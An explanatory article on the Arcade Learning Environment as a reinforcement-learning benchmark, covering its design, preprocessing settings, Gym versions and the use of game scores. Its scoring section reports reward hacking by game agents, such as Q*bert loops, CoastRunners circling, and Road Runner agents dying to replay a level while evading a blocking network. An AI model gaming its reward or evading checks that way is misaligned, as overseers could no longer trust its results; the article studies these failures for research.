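# Atari games as a benchmark for general learning: the Arcade Learning Environment and its scores

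## Why test general learning on games made for people

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) lets a computer program play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. It runs the games in an emulator, a program that imitates the old hardware, and passes the screen and the change in score to the program playing. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) proposed it as a test of general ability, meaning whether one learning method could handle dozens of different games without anyone rewriting it for each. It became the first widely used test of this kind in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. By 2025 many researchers considered it saturated because higher scores had become hard to get, but *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning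 Research* (Castro, 2025) argues for keeping it as a tool for understanding why algorithms work.

Bellemare and colleagues began by objecting that researchers usually tried a new algorithm on a handful of standard problems, adjusted its settings until it did well on them, and published the result. A good result obtained this way is weak evidence that the algorithm will do well on other problems, and it doesn't show how much expert labour it would take to adapt the algorithm to them.

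In Mountain Car, an old standard problem, a simulated car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain speed. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011), in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a designer who writes the known best strategy into the program. The program beats every competitor that learns, even though it learns nothing itself. This is an extreme case of what they call environment overfitting, in which a learning algorithm fits the test problem so closely that it does badly on other problems it was meant to solve. They do not accuse anyone of cheating, since a designer with a simulator can generate unlimited data, try setting after setting, and build knowledge of the problem into the program without noticing.

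### Space Invaders as a learning problem

In the Atari version of Space Invaders, the player slides a laser cannon along the bottom of the screen and shoots at rows of aliens, which move sideways, descend and fire back.

The *agent* is the program that plays the game. It receives the screen and picks a joystick action (left, right, fire, some combination, or nothing). The *reward* is the number the agent receives after each action. In the ALE this is usually the change in the game's score, so destroying an alien in the first row brings 5, destroying one in the sixth row brings 30, and most actions bring 0. An *episode* is one playthrough, from the reset until the aliens reach the bottom or destroy the last cannon, or until a time limit. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action, such as "always fire".

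Learning means finding a better policy, and better has an exact sense. Naddaf (2010), in *Game-Independent AI Agents for Playing Atari 2600 Console Games*, the University of Alberta master's thesis in which an early version of the ALE appears, defines the value of a policy π in a situation *s* as the reward the agent can expect from there to the end of the episode:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{T} \gamma^{k}\, r_{t+k+1} \;\middle|\; s_t = s\right]$$

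Here *r* is the reward at each step, *T* is the length of the episode, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If γ is 0.99, shooting a 30-point alien 100 steps from now counts for about 11 points.

Even in a simple game about shooting aliens, an agent has to learn which of its actions earned the points. The reward arrives when a shot lands, some frames after the agent fired, and by then the agent has taken other actions that had nothing to do with the hit. It needs many episodes to tell which action mattered.

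### Three criteria for a fair test

Bellemare and colleagues wanted test problems varied enough to support a claim of generality. Each problem should also be interesting enough to represent situations that might come up in practice, and should be created by an independent party to avoid experimenter bias.

Companies released over 500 original games for the Atari 2600, including shooters, puzzles, sports and adventure games (Naddaf's broader count is over 900). The games differ in their rules and rewards as well as their graphics. In Freeway, the player steers a chicken across a busy road for two minutes, earning one point per crossing, and cannot die. In Seaquest, a submarine with a dwindling oxygen supply earns 20 points for each shark it destroys. Rescuing a diver earns nothing at the time, but surfacing with six divers aboard earns 1,000 points. A program built to shoot whatever moves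 would make some progress in Space Invaders but none in Freeway. Castro later compared DQN, DeepMind's best-known Atari agent, with its successor Rainbow on different subsets of the ALE's games, and found that their ranking could change dramatically from one subset to the next.

"Interesting" is harder to define. The working assumption is that a game designed to hold a human player's attention is unlikely to be trivial, impossible or pointless. *General Atari 2600 Game Playing* (2010), a University of Alberta project page from the same research group, warns about techniques "so general as to be vacuous", meaning methods that apply to everything in principle but do nothing useful on any problem people care about.

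Games made for the public also have awkward features that researchers leave out of their own versions. Bellemare and colleagues compare Atari Pong with laboratory versions written for experiments. A laboratory game lasted 200 to 1,000 steps, while the Atari game can easily run to 10,000. The laboratory paddle moved by simple mechanics, while predicting the Atari paddle's movement exactly requires knowing the player's last 18 actions. In Space Invaders, the aliens speed up nonlinearly as their number falls. Researchers did not add these quirks to test learning, and real problems have many similar ones.

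There is less evidence that the games represent practical problems than that they interest people. Castro points out that most reinforcement learning research never aimed to produce superhuman video game players. Researchers hoped the methods would carry over to real problems, but most real applications so far, perhaps all, have needed a team of specialists to make them work.

Independence is the easiest criterion to check. Programmers wrote these games for paying players around 1980, decades before the algorithms under test existed, so they cannot have designed the games to suit those algorithms. But researchers still choose which games to include, and once the set is public, anyone can tune an algorithm to it.

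Whiteson and colleagues had proposed a different protection against tuning. Each trial would use a new problem drawn from a family of problems. In one family, a helicopter must hover in a wind whose speed the agent does not know beforehand. Their strictest version keeps the family secret and has a neutral third party run the tests. This protects better against tuning than a fixed set of games can, but researchers have to invent the family, and its problems differ only in ways they thought of. Bellemare and colleagues instead proposed tuning an algorithm on a few games and then testing it, ideally once, on the rest.

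### The tests available in 2012

The ALE's closest rival in spirit was the General Game Playing competition, which a Stanford group had run every year since 2005. In each match, a central program sends the competing programs the full rules of a game they have never seen, written in a formal logical language. It gives them some time to prepare, then periodically requests a move (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013, *The International General Game Playing Competition*). The organisers compose the games themselves, often as variations on familiar ones, such as checkers on a cylindrical board.

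Since the rules are known, a program can simulate many semi-random games from the current position and choose the move that turned out best. By 2012 nearly every entrant used some form of this technique, called Monte Carlo tree search. The competition does test generality, but Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) object in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* that it rewards reasoning from a complete rule book, whereas a learner would have to find the rules by playing. Someone also has to write the rules down, which takes under 50 lines for tic-tac-toe and several hundred for chess. Naddaf judged that doing the same for Space Invaders would be possible in theory but infeasible in practice.

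Genesereth and Björnsson end their June 2013 article with a list of possible extensions. In the most ambitious, players would get only sensors, controls and a "utility meter", and would know nothing else about the world. They thought this "not likely to be worked on soon". The journal version of the ALE paper came out the same month. In ALE, the screen serves as the sensors, the joystick as the controls and the score as the utility meter.

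Reinforcement learning had its own competitions. The workshop programme at ICML (2008), a large machine-learning conference, lists six contests: Mountain Car, Tetris, helicopter control, a robot-soccer exercise called Keepaway, a real-time strategy game, and a "Polyathlon" that mixed several problems. Whiteson, Tanner and White (2010) explain in *Report on the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition* that the organisers had redesigned the evaluation to discourage overfitting and favour robust learning methods. Bellemare and colleagues still objected that researchers supplied most of the problems, which therefore reflected what the field was already working on, and that agents usually received a ready-made summary of the situation. In a 2009 contest built on a Super Mario clone, the software gave each agent the positions of Mario and the monsters and the type of every tile, whereas an Atari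 agent has to find the monsters in the picture.

The third alternative came from theory. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed to measure an agent's intelligence by its performance over every environment that a computer could possibly run:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

*E* is the set of all such environments (with a cap on total reward), *V* is the reward the agent π can expect in environment μ, and *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. Simpler environments therefore get more weight, about a thousandth for one with a 10-bit program and about a millionth for one with a 20-bit program. This is hard to improve on as a definition of generality, but it can't be used as a test because no procedure can compute *K* for every environment.

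In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness built a version of the measure that can be run on a computer. They generated random programs in a minimal programming language with eight symbols, plus one they added for chance events. They treated each program as an environment, let the agent interact with it, and averaged the rewards. Random sampling produces short programs more often, so the average already gives them more weight. But the results depend on the language used, and Legg and Veness expected that choice to matter a good deal for agents of limited power. The environments are also no more interesting than one would expect of random code in such a simple language. The ALE paper, which Veness co-authored, concludes that specifying interesting enough environments remains the main obstacle to this approach.

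Schaul and colleagues had tried to partly overcome that obstacle by sampling from a language that can only describe games. They expected the objection that most random games would be meaningless, and answered that every agent fails the impossible games and passes the trivial ones, so the ranking depends on the rest. That seems right about the ranking, but much of the computing time would go to games that don't distinguish between agents. Schaul's group also found no existing language that was both broad and compact enough. Commercial games have already been filtered, but using them gives up the theory's weighting, which determines how much each game should count.

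### Why a console from 1977

*Human-Level AI's Killer Application* (Laird and VanLent, 2001) recommended commercial games for AI research because their worlds were becoming more complex and realistic. Bellemare and colleagues chose older Atari games because the consoles of 2012 had visuals and controls approaching the complexity of the real world, far beyond what a learning program could handle from the raw picture. The Atari's small processor and memory kept its games simple enough that a learning program had some chance of improving at them, though people still found them hard.

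Atari games are simple because the console's hardware was limited. Had researchers instead cut a modern game down to a manageable size, they would have chosen what to leave out, and the game would no longer have met the third criterion. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still places the ALE between toy grid-worlds (small puzzles on a board of squares) and real robots. Bellemare and colleagues expected researchers to outgrow the platform eventually, and suggested moving on to the Commodore 64 and then to Nintendo's consoles.

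Atari games are also practical for testing. Each game keeps its own score, so nobody has to judge how well an agent played, and an ordinary computer can run the games much faster than the console did.

A few groups had already used Atari games, one or two at a time. In 2008, Diuk, Cohen and Littman taught a program to pass the first screen of Pitfall!, using object detection written for that game. Others worked on restricted or home-made versions of Frogger and Pong. In 2012, Hausknecht and colleagues presented a method for general game playing with results on two games. Bellemare and colleagues thought two games were too few to assess how general the method was.

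Naddaf wrote in a thesis that getting a program to play a single Atari game can be fairly easy, but getting one to play many is hard. So Naddaf developed and tuned several agents on four games (Space Invaders, Freeway, Seaquest and Asterix) and then ran them on 50 others picked at random. Some of the agents learned from the screen or the console's memory, while others did not learn and used the emulator to look ahead.

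Testing on 50 games made it possible to study what makes a game hard. Naddaf compared each agent with a baseline that always repeats its single best action, and separated out the games with late rewards, in which random play almost never scores. The best learning agent beat the baseline in 80% of the ordinary games and 50% of the games with late rewards. The simpler of the two look-ahead methods beat it in 93% and 60%. Naddaf used a loose significance level of 0.07, but all five agents did worse when rewards came late.

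## How the Arcade Learning Environment turns a game into a learning problem

Naddaf could run the same agents on more than 50 games because the software gave every game the same controls and signals. The console output only picture and sound, so the score appeared only as part of the picture, and no separate signal marked the end of a game. The ALE supplies both the score and an end-of-game signal. Researchers have since added more layers between the game and the agent, and some of their settings change scores a good deal.

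### One step of play

An Atari joystick has nine positions, the center and eight directions. The player can press the fire button in any of them, so there are 18 actions. The ALE numbers them from 0 (do nothing) to 17 (down and left while firing).

Suppose an agent playing Space Invaders picks action 11, which moves right while firing. The ALE passes the action to Stella, the emulator it is built on, and Stella runs the game's original code for one frame, a sixtieth of a second of play. The ALE then returns a screen 160 pixels wide and 210 high, with each pixel in one of 128 colours. It also returns the reward, which is 0 because the shot is still in the air, and reports that the game is not over.

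The Farama Foundation now maintains the ALE, and its *C++ Interface* documentation includes the code for a complete agent that plays at random. Until the game is over, the agent picks one of the 18 actions, applies it and adds the reward to a running total. A learning agent uses the same loop, but with a better way of picking the action and code that learns from the result.

The Atari console has its own reset switch, some games restart when the player presses a button, and others restart by themselves after a while. An agent could move from one playthrough into the next without anyone noticing, so the ALE stops the emulation at the end of an episode and waits for a separate reset command. Farama Foundation's *Environments* lists eight games, including Breakout, that stay frozen at the start until the player presses something. Breakout needs another press of the fire button after every lost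 life. An agent that never fires in Breakout sees a still picture, earns nothing, and never reaches the end of the game.

### Finding the score in 128 bytes

The Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory, which must hold the score, the remaining lives and the positions of the aliens. Someone who knows which bytes hold the score can read it directly, which is easier than recognising digits in the picture.

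Bellemare and colleagues built a game-handling layer on this idea, with a small hand-written module for each game. In the ALE source code in Docs.rs' *ale-sys 0.1.2*, each module has to inspect the emulated console after every step, work out the reward, usually by comparing the new score with the old one, and check whether the game has ended. It also has to list the actions that matter in that game and count the remaining lives if the game has them.

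A game does not work in the ALE without a module, because there is no general way to find the score. The platform therefore grew in batches, with 28 new games in the 2021 release. A sister project for other consoles, such as the Sega Genesis, takes the same approach. Farama Foundation's *Game Integration* describes how to add a game by defining a starting state, a reward function and an end condition, and listing the memory addresses of the relevant variables.

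The modules make the games less independent of AI research, because ALE developers decided which bytes count as the score and what counts as the end, and they sometimes got it wrong. Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* record fixes to the end of the game in Q\*bert in 2017, the count of lives in Gravitar in 2019, and the game-over signal in Chopper Command in 2022. An agent trained on one of these games before its fix was learning a slightly different problem from an agent trained after it.

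The game file can differ too. Publishers sold versions of Breakout with different colour encodings in North America, Asia and Russia, and these play alike but can look very different. Since 2021 the ALE has accepted only files that match a list of known copies, a rule its maintainers explained when they announced version 0.7.

### Saving and restoring the game

The full state of an Atari game is a small amount of data, made up of the memory and the contents of a few registers and timers. A program can copy this state, play on, and then restore the copy.

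Naddaf's look-ahead agents depended on saving and restoring the emulator's state. Such an agent saves the current state, simulates an action and what might follow, restores the state, tries the next action, and then plays the one that turned out best. The work grows quickly with the number of actions. Looking three decisions ahead means simulating 5,832 sequences with 18 actions, but only 216 with six. Bellemare and colleagues got much of this reduction automatically by trying the actions from the same saved state, comparing the results, and keeping only one of any actions that led to the same state.

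The ALE offers two kinds of copy of the emulator's state because the emulator can behave randomly. In one common setting, sticky actions, it sometimes ignores the agent's choice and repeats the previous action. For planning, the *Arcade Learning Environment Technical Manual (v.0.6.0)* (Machado, Hausknecht and Bellemare, 2017) recommends the copy that leaves out the random-number generator. If the copy included the generator, every simulated future would contain the same repeats that are about to happen in the real game, and the agent could plan around them. The full copy is meant for storing a run and resuming it exactly.

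Resuming a game exactly was hard because some cartridges generate random numbers from whatever state the console is in, and the ALE did not fully control that state until version 0.7. The maintainers had observed this randomness, to varying degrees, in 20% of the supported games.

In the usual learning setting, an agent can't return to an earlier moment in the game, just as a human player can't. Scores from agents that save and restore the game's state therefore aren't directly comparable with scores from agents that only play forward.

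### From raw frames to the agent's input

Hardly any learning agent works directly on the raw stream of 60 pictures a second. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes three standard preprocessing steps, and most researchers also shrink each picture.

The first step is frame skip. The agent chooses an action and the emulator repeats it for several frames, usually four. At four frames, the agent makes 15 decisions a second, which speeds up training and simplifies learning. Suppose a shot takes one second to hit an alien worth 30 points. Without frame skip, the reward arrives 60 decisions after the shot, and a discount factor of 0.99 reduces it to about 16 points. With a frame skip of four, it arrives after 15 decisions and is reduced to only about 26. There are also fewer actions in between that might wrongly get the credit. Bellemare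 and colleagues skipped five frames, but four became standard after DeepMind's DQN used it. Frame skip also makes training budgets harder to report clearly, because DQN's 200 million frames are only 50 million decisions.

The second step deals with flicker. Televisions of the 1970s had a phosphor coating that kept glowing briefly after the beam passed, so programmers could draw an object on every other frame and the player would still see it. An emulator's frames don't have this glow, so the object may be missing from any one of them. Frame skip can make this worse, because an agent that sees only frames 4, 8, 12 and so on never sees an object that the game draws only on odd frames.

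The usual remedy is to keep the larger value at each pixel from the last two frames. A bright object on a dark background then appears at full brightness even if it was in only one of them. Bellemare and colleagues had instead blended the two frames, which leaves the object visible but fainter. The ALE's default setting for blending changed to off in June 2015, on in October 2015, and off again in 2017, so an unchanged program could receive different images depending on the version.

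Most libraries then convert the picture to shades of grey and shrink it to 84 by 84 pixels, mainly to save computing. This leaves 7,056 numbers instead of the 100,800 in the original full-colour picture.

The last step is frame stacking. A single picture of Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is going, so the software gives the agent the four most recent processed pictures together. The agent can then work out the direction from the change in position. With the standard settings, an agent that has just received frame 16 gets one picture made from frames 3 and 4, one from 7 and 8, one from 11 and 12, and one from 15 and 16. The stack covers 16 frames, or about a quarter of a second, and the agent never sees half of them.

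### Why the screen is not the state

Textbook reinforcement learning describes a problem as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which has five parts:

$$\mathcal{M} = \langle \mathcal{X}, \mathcal{A}, \rho_0, \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{P} \rangle$$

$\mathcal{X}$ is the set of states, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions, and $\rho_0$ the probability of starting in each state. $\mathcal{R}$ gives the reward for taking an action in a state, and $\mathcal{P}$ gives the probability of each possible next state. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so an agent that knows the current state gains nothing from remembering how it got there. Many of the theory's guarantees depend on this property.

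In a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives an observation instead of the state, and several states may produce the same observation. The best choice can then depend on what the agent saw earlier, so a policy that uses only the current observation is generally not the best one.

Castro examines what each part of the MDP corresponds to in the ALE. The software researchers run differs from the obvious mapping, in which states are screens, actions are joystick positions and the emulator supplies the transitions.

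| Part of the MDP | Obvious reading | What the agent usually gets |
|---|---|---|
| States | Single screens | Four processed pictures, taken from 16 frames |
| Actions | All 18 joystick events | A reduced set that varies by game, with only 4 in Breakout |
| Start | The same opening position every time | The position after a random number of "do nothing" actions, up to 30 |
| Reward | The change in score | The change in score, clipped to between −1 and 1 |
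| Transitions | The emulator | The emulator plus frame skip, often sticky actions, and sometimes a rule that ends the episode early |

A single screen can't serve as the state. In Pong, for example, the same picture can appear whether the ball is moving left or right. The underlying game does fit the textbook description of a Markov decision process (MDP). Machado and colleagues note that the contents of memory and the joystick inputs are enough to infer the emulator's next state. The ALE can give an agent those 128 bytes of memory instead of the picture, and the agent would then face something close to an ordinary MDP. Most research uses the picture, because the aim is an agent that learns from what it sees.

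Frame stacking reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The movement of Pong's paddle depends on the player's earlier actions, which the stack doesn't include. DeepMind's 2015 paper on DQN defined the state as the entire sequence of observations and actions so far. This satisfies the Markov property, but the program kept only the four stacked frames.

Castro also argues that the ALE is not an MDP if a single screen is treated as the state, citing experiments in which changing the number of frames skipped or stacked had a large effect on results. The stacking results are the better evidence, because older screens would add no information if one screen were the full state. Changing the frame skip would affect results even in a perfect MDP, since it changes how often the agent can act.

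The mismatch matters most for methods that learn to predict what the game will do next, particularly if their theory assumes that the agent sees the true state. It also matters to anyone applying an algorithm to a new problem, since its success on Atari may depend partly on the preprocessing.

### Options that change the results

Castro measured the effect of several of these options by training DQN with different settings, using five random seeds for each. The tests of frame skip and frame stacking used Atari-5, a set of five games that other researchers chose because results on them predict results on the full suite. Both settings made a big difference to the learning curves, so two papers can report different scores for DQN even when the learning algorithm is the same. The tests don't establish that four is the best number in general, because DQN's other settings had been tuned for the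 usual Atari setup.

The reduced action set also had a large effect. In Phoenix, a shooting game, pushing the stick up and left does the same as pushing it left, and after dropping such duplicates the ALE offers 8 actions instead of 18. Space Invaders needs only 6. An agent that starts by acting at random wastes less time with the smaller set, but the set also gives it information about the game that it would otherwise have had to learn. Castro objects that the suite ends up with different action sets for different games, and that some games are no longer as hard as they were meant to be. When the maintainers introduced a new set of standard environments in 2021, they made all 18 actions the default, but in early 2022 they went back to the reduced set to match the work that had followed DQN. In *Environment Specifications*, the Farama Foundation asks researchers to report which set they used.

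The third option sets whether an episode ends when the player loses a life. Space Invaders gives the player several lives. If the episode runs until the last one is gone, losing the first reduces an agent's expected reward only a little, because it can keep scoring. If training treats each lost life as the end of the episode, expected future reward drops to zero at that moment, and the agent learns sooner to avoid being hit. It also loses any reason to give up a life for points when doing so would raise its score over the whole game.

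DeepMind ended DQN's training episodes at each lost life but still tested it on whole games. Machado and colleagues doubted that ending episodes early helped, citing later work in which it hurt performance. They recommended using only the game-over signal, partly because they wanted agents to use as little game-specific information as possible. Castro's runs again showed a large difference between training with and without this change. Which method researchers use often depends on the library they install, since ending episodes at each lost life is off by default in Gymnasium and Google's Dopamine but on by default in Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL.

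### Gym and Gymnasium

Most researchers use the ALE through a toolkit rather than calling it directly. In 2016 OpenAI released Gym, which put the ALE and many other test problems behind one interface, so that an agent written for one could run on the others with few changes. *OpenAI Gym* (2016) promised numbered versions of each environment, so that results would stay meaningful as the software changed. Gym became the de facto standard, according to *Gymnasium* (2024), the paper on its maintained successor.

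For years Gym used its own copy of the ALE, which lagged behind the official version. The maintainers replaced that copy in 2021, and in 2024 they moved the ALE from Gym, which nobody was updating any more, to Gymnasium.

The version numbers did keep old results reproducible, but they also left a single game with several meanings. Farama Foundation's *SpaceInvaders* lists these variants, among others:

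| Name | Frames per action | Chance that the previous action repeats |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceInvaders-v0 | 2, 3 or 4 at random | 25% |
| SpaceInvaders-v4 | 2, 3 or 4 at random | 0% |
| SpaceInvadersNoFrameskip-v4 | 1 | 0% |
| ALE/SpaceInvaders-v5 | 4 | 25% |

A paper that reports a score "on Space Invaders" without the full environment name doesn't specify which of these problems the agent faced. According to the documentation, the 25% setting can lower an agent's performance, so v4 and v5 scores are not directly comparable. In 2025 the maintainers cut the package's registered Atari environments from 960 to 210, keeping the v5 environments and the popular NoFrameskip-v4 ones, to which researchers add their own preprocessing.

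### A continuous joystick

Until 2024 the ALE accepted only 18 discrete actions. This suited algorithms like DQN, which estimates a value for every action and picks the highest, and so can't choose among infinitely many. Algorithms for continuous control, such as steering a robot's joints, output numbers instead, and researchers mostly tested them on simulated robots. *CALE* (Farebrother and Castro, 2024) added a continuous mode to the ALE so that both kinds of algorithm could play the same games.

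A player can move the stick anywhere within a circle, but the console registers only nine positions. In the continuous mode, the agent gives three numbers: how far to push the stick (*r*, from 0 to 1), in which direction (the angle θ), and how hard to press the fire button. The software converts the first two into a horizontal position *r* cos θ and a vertical position *r* sin θ, and compares each with a threshold. For example, a stick pushed 0.61 of the way towards the upper left, at an angle of 2.53 radians, is 0.50 to the left and 0.35 up. With a threshold of 0.3, the console registers up and left, but with 0.4 it registers only left.

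A high threshold makes the stick unresponsive. At an exact diagonal, a fully pushed stick reaches only 0.71 on each axis, so any threshold above that rules out the diagonal actions. Farebrother and Castro found that higher thresholds gave worse scores, and used 0.5. The game doesn't change, because both modes produce the same 18 events.

Until a fix in May 2026, the continuous code gave the wrong action to an agent that moved down and left, so scores from before and after that release may not be comparable. Paddle games remain awkward because people played Pong and Breakout with a dial that turned smoothly, but Farebrother and Castro kept the fixed left and right movements that the ALE had always used for these games.

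They tested the new mode with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm for continuous control. After 200 million frames on each of 60 games, SAC scored about 0.4 on a scale where 1.0 is human level, far below DQN. They think the most likely reason is that nobody had tuned SAC for these games, while DQN had been tuned for them over years.

The missing reduced action set is a less convincing explanation for the gap between SAC and DQN. Bowling, Pong and Space Invaders all need just six actions in the ordinary ALE, yet SAC beat DQN at Bowling, roughly matched it at Pong and lost at Space Invaders. Continuous actions don't seem to be the main handicap either, because a version of SAC that chose among the ordinary joystick actions did much worse than the continuous version.

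## The game score as reward and as a measure of progress

Farebrother and Castro compared SAC and DQN agents that each learned from changes in the game score, and they also used the score to decide which agent was better. Almost all Atari research uses the score in both ways.

The argument for trusting the score has four premises. Software computes it, so nobody has to judge how well an agent played. A given score in a game means the same thing for every player. The designers who chose what earns points had no stake in which learning algorithm would do best. A player's score rises long before the player masters the game, so it reflects small improvements. If all four premises are true, an agent whose average score rises is getting better at the game, and anyone can check this. The premises hold well enough in many games, but each fails in at least one.

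### Scoring without a judge

The ALE keeps score automatically. Human referees would be impractical for Atari research because, as Machado and colleagues point out, the usual training run of 200 million frames on one game amounts to about 38 days of continuous play.

But without a person watching, there is also no one to disallow points. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing the colour of each cube it lands on, and moves to the next round once all of them have changed. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents on Q\*bert and seven other games with an evolution strategy. Their program makes 798 copies of a neural network with small random changes, lets each copy play an episode, and combines the changes from the 50 highest-scoring copies into the next network. It repeats this for hours on hundreds of processors.

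One of the Q\*bert agents stopped trying to finish the level. It waited until an enemy was right beside it and jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died, and the points for killing it earned back the lost life, so the agent did this over and over.

Another agent completed the first level and then hopped between platforms, seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the second round. The platforms started to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million before the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why this happened. The same network scored low in 22 of 30 test games that differed only in their opening conditions, but its average over all 30 was still 263,242, compared with 16,673 and 5,137 for the networks from the two other training runs.

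Whether this is a success depends on what the score is supposed to measure. The training procedure selected only for points, and it found a very large number of them. The result is fair evidence that the method is good at finding reward, but poor evidence that the agent can play Q\*bert as people understand the game. A reader can't tell from the average of 263,242 whether the agent was playing that way, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues found out by watching the agents play.

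### When the same score means different things

In Tennis, two very different players can get the same score. The agent gains a point when it wins a rally and loses one when its opponent does. Bellemare and colleagues found that a random player averaged −24.0, while an agent that took no action averaged 0 because it never served and so never lost a point. A player good enough to draw with the opponent would also score 0.

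In Tennis, the five learning agents all scored between −0.2 and −0.1, so they had more or less learned to avoid playing. Doing nothing also scored better than learning in Double Dunk, a basketball game, and in Journey Escape. It scored 0 in both, while the best learning agents scored −13.1 and −8,441. A game of Tennis in which nobody serves never ends, which is one reason the ALE can stop an episode after a fixed number of frames.

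The time limit on each episode affects what a score means. Bellemare and colleagues stopped each episode after five minutes of play. Chrabaszcz and colleagues allowed 25,000 steps, or about 28 minutes at four frames per step, and the million points in Q\*bert depended on having that much time.

The starting point also affects the score. Some researchers start test episodes from positions that a human player reached, to make memorised play less useful. Machado and colleagues note that an agent can score 21 in a full game of Pong, but not if it takes over when the game is well under way. Scores on the same game are comparable only if the agents started from the same kind of position and had the same amount of time.

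### Points chosen by the games' programmers

Castro argues that independently made games also help to avoid faulty reward functions, which let an agent collect reward without doing what the designer intended. Castro's example of the danger is an odd one, because it comes from such a game. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game made for people. The game itself awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent learned to circle through three of the targets instead of finishing the race. Using independently made games stops researchers from shaping the rewards to suit their algorithm, but a game's own programmers can leave the same kind of loophole.

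Machado and colleagues warn that an agent can sometimes maximise its score in an Atari game by repeating a loop of small rewards and ignoring what people would consider the goal. In Road Runner, for example, agents have learned to get killed near the end of the first level so that they can play it again. In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a second network to block the moves that led to these deaths. The agent learned to get killed in the top right corner of the screen, where the second network failed to stop it.

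Programmers also add large bonuses to make a game more exciting, and these attract learning programs too. In Space Invaders, the best agent that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained hit the mother ship, which occasionally crosses the top of the screen, with 100% accuracy. In Alien, their agent picked up an item that makes the player invincible, then stood where new enemies appear and killed them as they arrived, but it couldn't tell when the invincibility was about to run out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues attributed this behaviour, which sometimes came at the expense of the main objective, to leaving the rewards at their original size.

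Most learning agents don't receive the game's points unchanged. Reward sizes vary so much between games that a setting such as the learning rate, which controls how far each experience changes the network, might work in one game and fail in the next. To deal with this, Bellemare and colleagues divided every reward by the first one the agent received. If the first alien it shot was worth 5 points, a 30-point alien counted as 6. DeepMind instead clipped DQN's rewards to between −1 and 1, so both aliens counted as 1.

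Clipping lets the same settings work on many games, but it means researchers have altered the games' points. Castro notes that the agent then can't distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000. A Space Invaders agent trained with clipping has no reason to prefer the mother ship to an ordinary alien, although the mother ship adds more to its published score. The evolution strategy didn't need clipping because it only ranked the 798 copies by score and ignored the size of the gaps.

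### Points along the way

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, and each brick earns points. In Bellemare and colleagues' tests, random play averaged 1.5 points, their best learning agent reached 5.2, and a search method that looked ahead with the emulator reached 364. That leaves a wide range between the last two scores in which to compare other agents. Researchers can also plot the score during training to see early on whether an agent is learning.

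In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must get down a ladder, across a room, past a skull and up to a key before earning a single point. Machado and colleagues say that in such games an agent may need thousands of actions to reach its first reward. Four of the five learning agents in the original tests averaged less than half a point, and the fifth averaged 10.7. Both search methods scored 0, even though they could try out moves in advance. An agent that dies one jump short of the key gets the same score as one that walks off the first ledge, so the score doesn't show which came closer.

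Pitfall! and Tennis are even harder, because random play is more likely to lose points than gain them. An agent that is just starting to learn therefore improves its score by standing still instead of playing.

Pursuing a higher score can also leave an agent stuck on a poor strategy. On Seaquest, most of Chrabaszcz and colleagues' runs arrived at much the same strategy, in which the submarine dived to the bottom and fired left and right until its oxygen ran out. They think the method had trouble leaving this strategy because it scored far more than random play. A better strategy would have needed several new skills at once, including going up for air, and small random changes to the network rarely produce them together.

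In Freeway, an agent can score well without skill. An agent that always took the same action, moving up the screen, got its chicken across the road 21 times in Bellemare and colleagues' tests, while the five learning agents scored between 11.3 and 19.1. Someone who saw only the learning agents' scores rise from 0 could have thought they were learning to dodge traffic.

### Putting different games on one scale

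Even where the score works well within a game, it can't be compared with the score of another game. These are some of the average scores Bellemare and colleagues reported. The simple baselines are random play, always taking the same action, and taking the same action 95% of the time.

| Game | Random play | Best simple baseline | Best learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −20.9 | −20.8 | −19.0 |
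| Breakout | 1.5 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Freeway | 0.0 | 22.5 | 19.1 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.3 | 0.3 | 10.7 |
| Venture | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.0 |
| Asteroids | 1,526.7 | 1,526.7 | 907.3 |
| Zaxxon | 0.0 | 2.0 | 3,365.1 |
| Atlantis | 33,058.4 | 33,058.4 | 62,687.0 |

A gain of ten points would be large in Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, but negligible in Atlantis. The highest scores in the table also don't correspond to the best play. In Asteroids, for example, the agent scored 907, which was worse than random play.

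The usual solution is to choose two reference scores for each game and report where the agent falls between them:

$$z = \frac{s - \min}{\max - \min}$$

Here *s* is the agent's score. An agent that matches the lower reference gets 0 and one that matches the upper reference gets 1, but results can fall below 0 or above 1. The hard part is choosing the references, and Bellemare and colleagues tried three ways to do so.

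The simplest way to compare scores across games is to divide an agent's score by the absolute value of a random player's average score in the same game. In Freeway, random play scores almost nothing, so a learning agent's 10 or 20 points become a scaled score in the thousands. In Asteroids, random play does so well that no learning agent reached a scaled score of 1.

The normalised score also depends on how many points players start with. In Pong, the best learning agent's score of −19.0 normalises to −0.91 and random play's score to −1, so the two look nearly equal. If Pong gave every player 21 points at the start, the same play would score 2.0 for the agent and 0.1 for random play, and the agent's normalised score would be 20.

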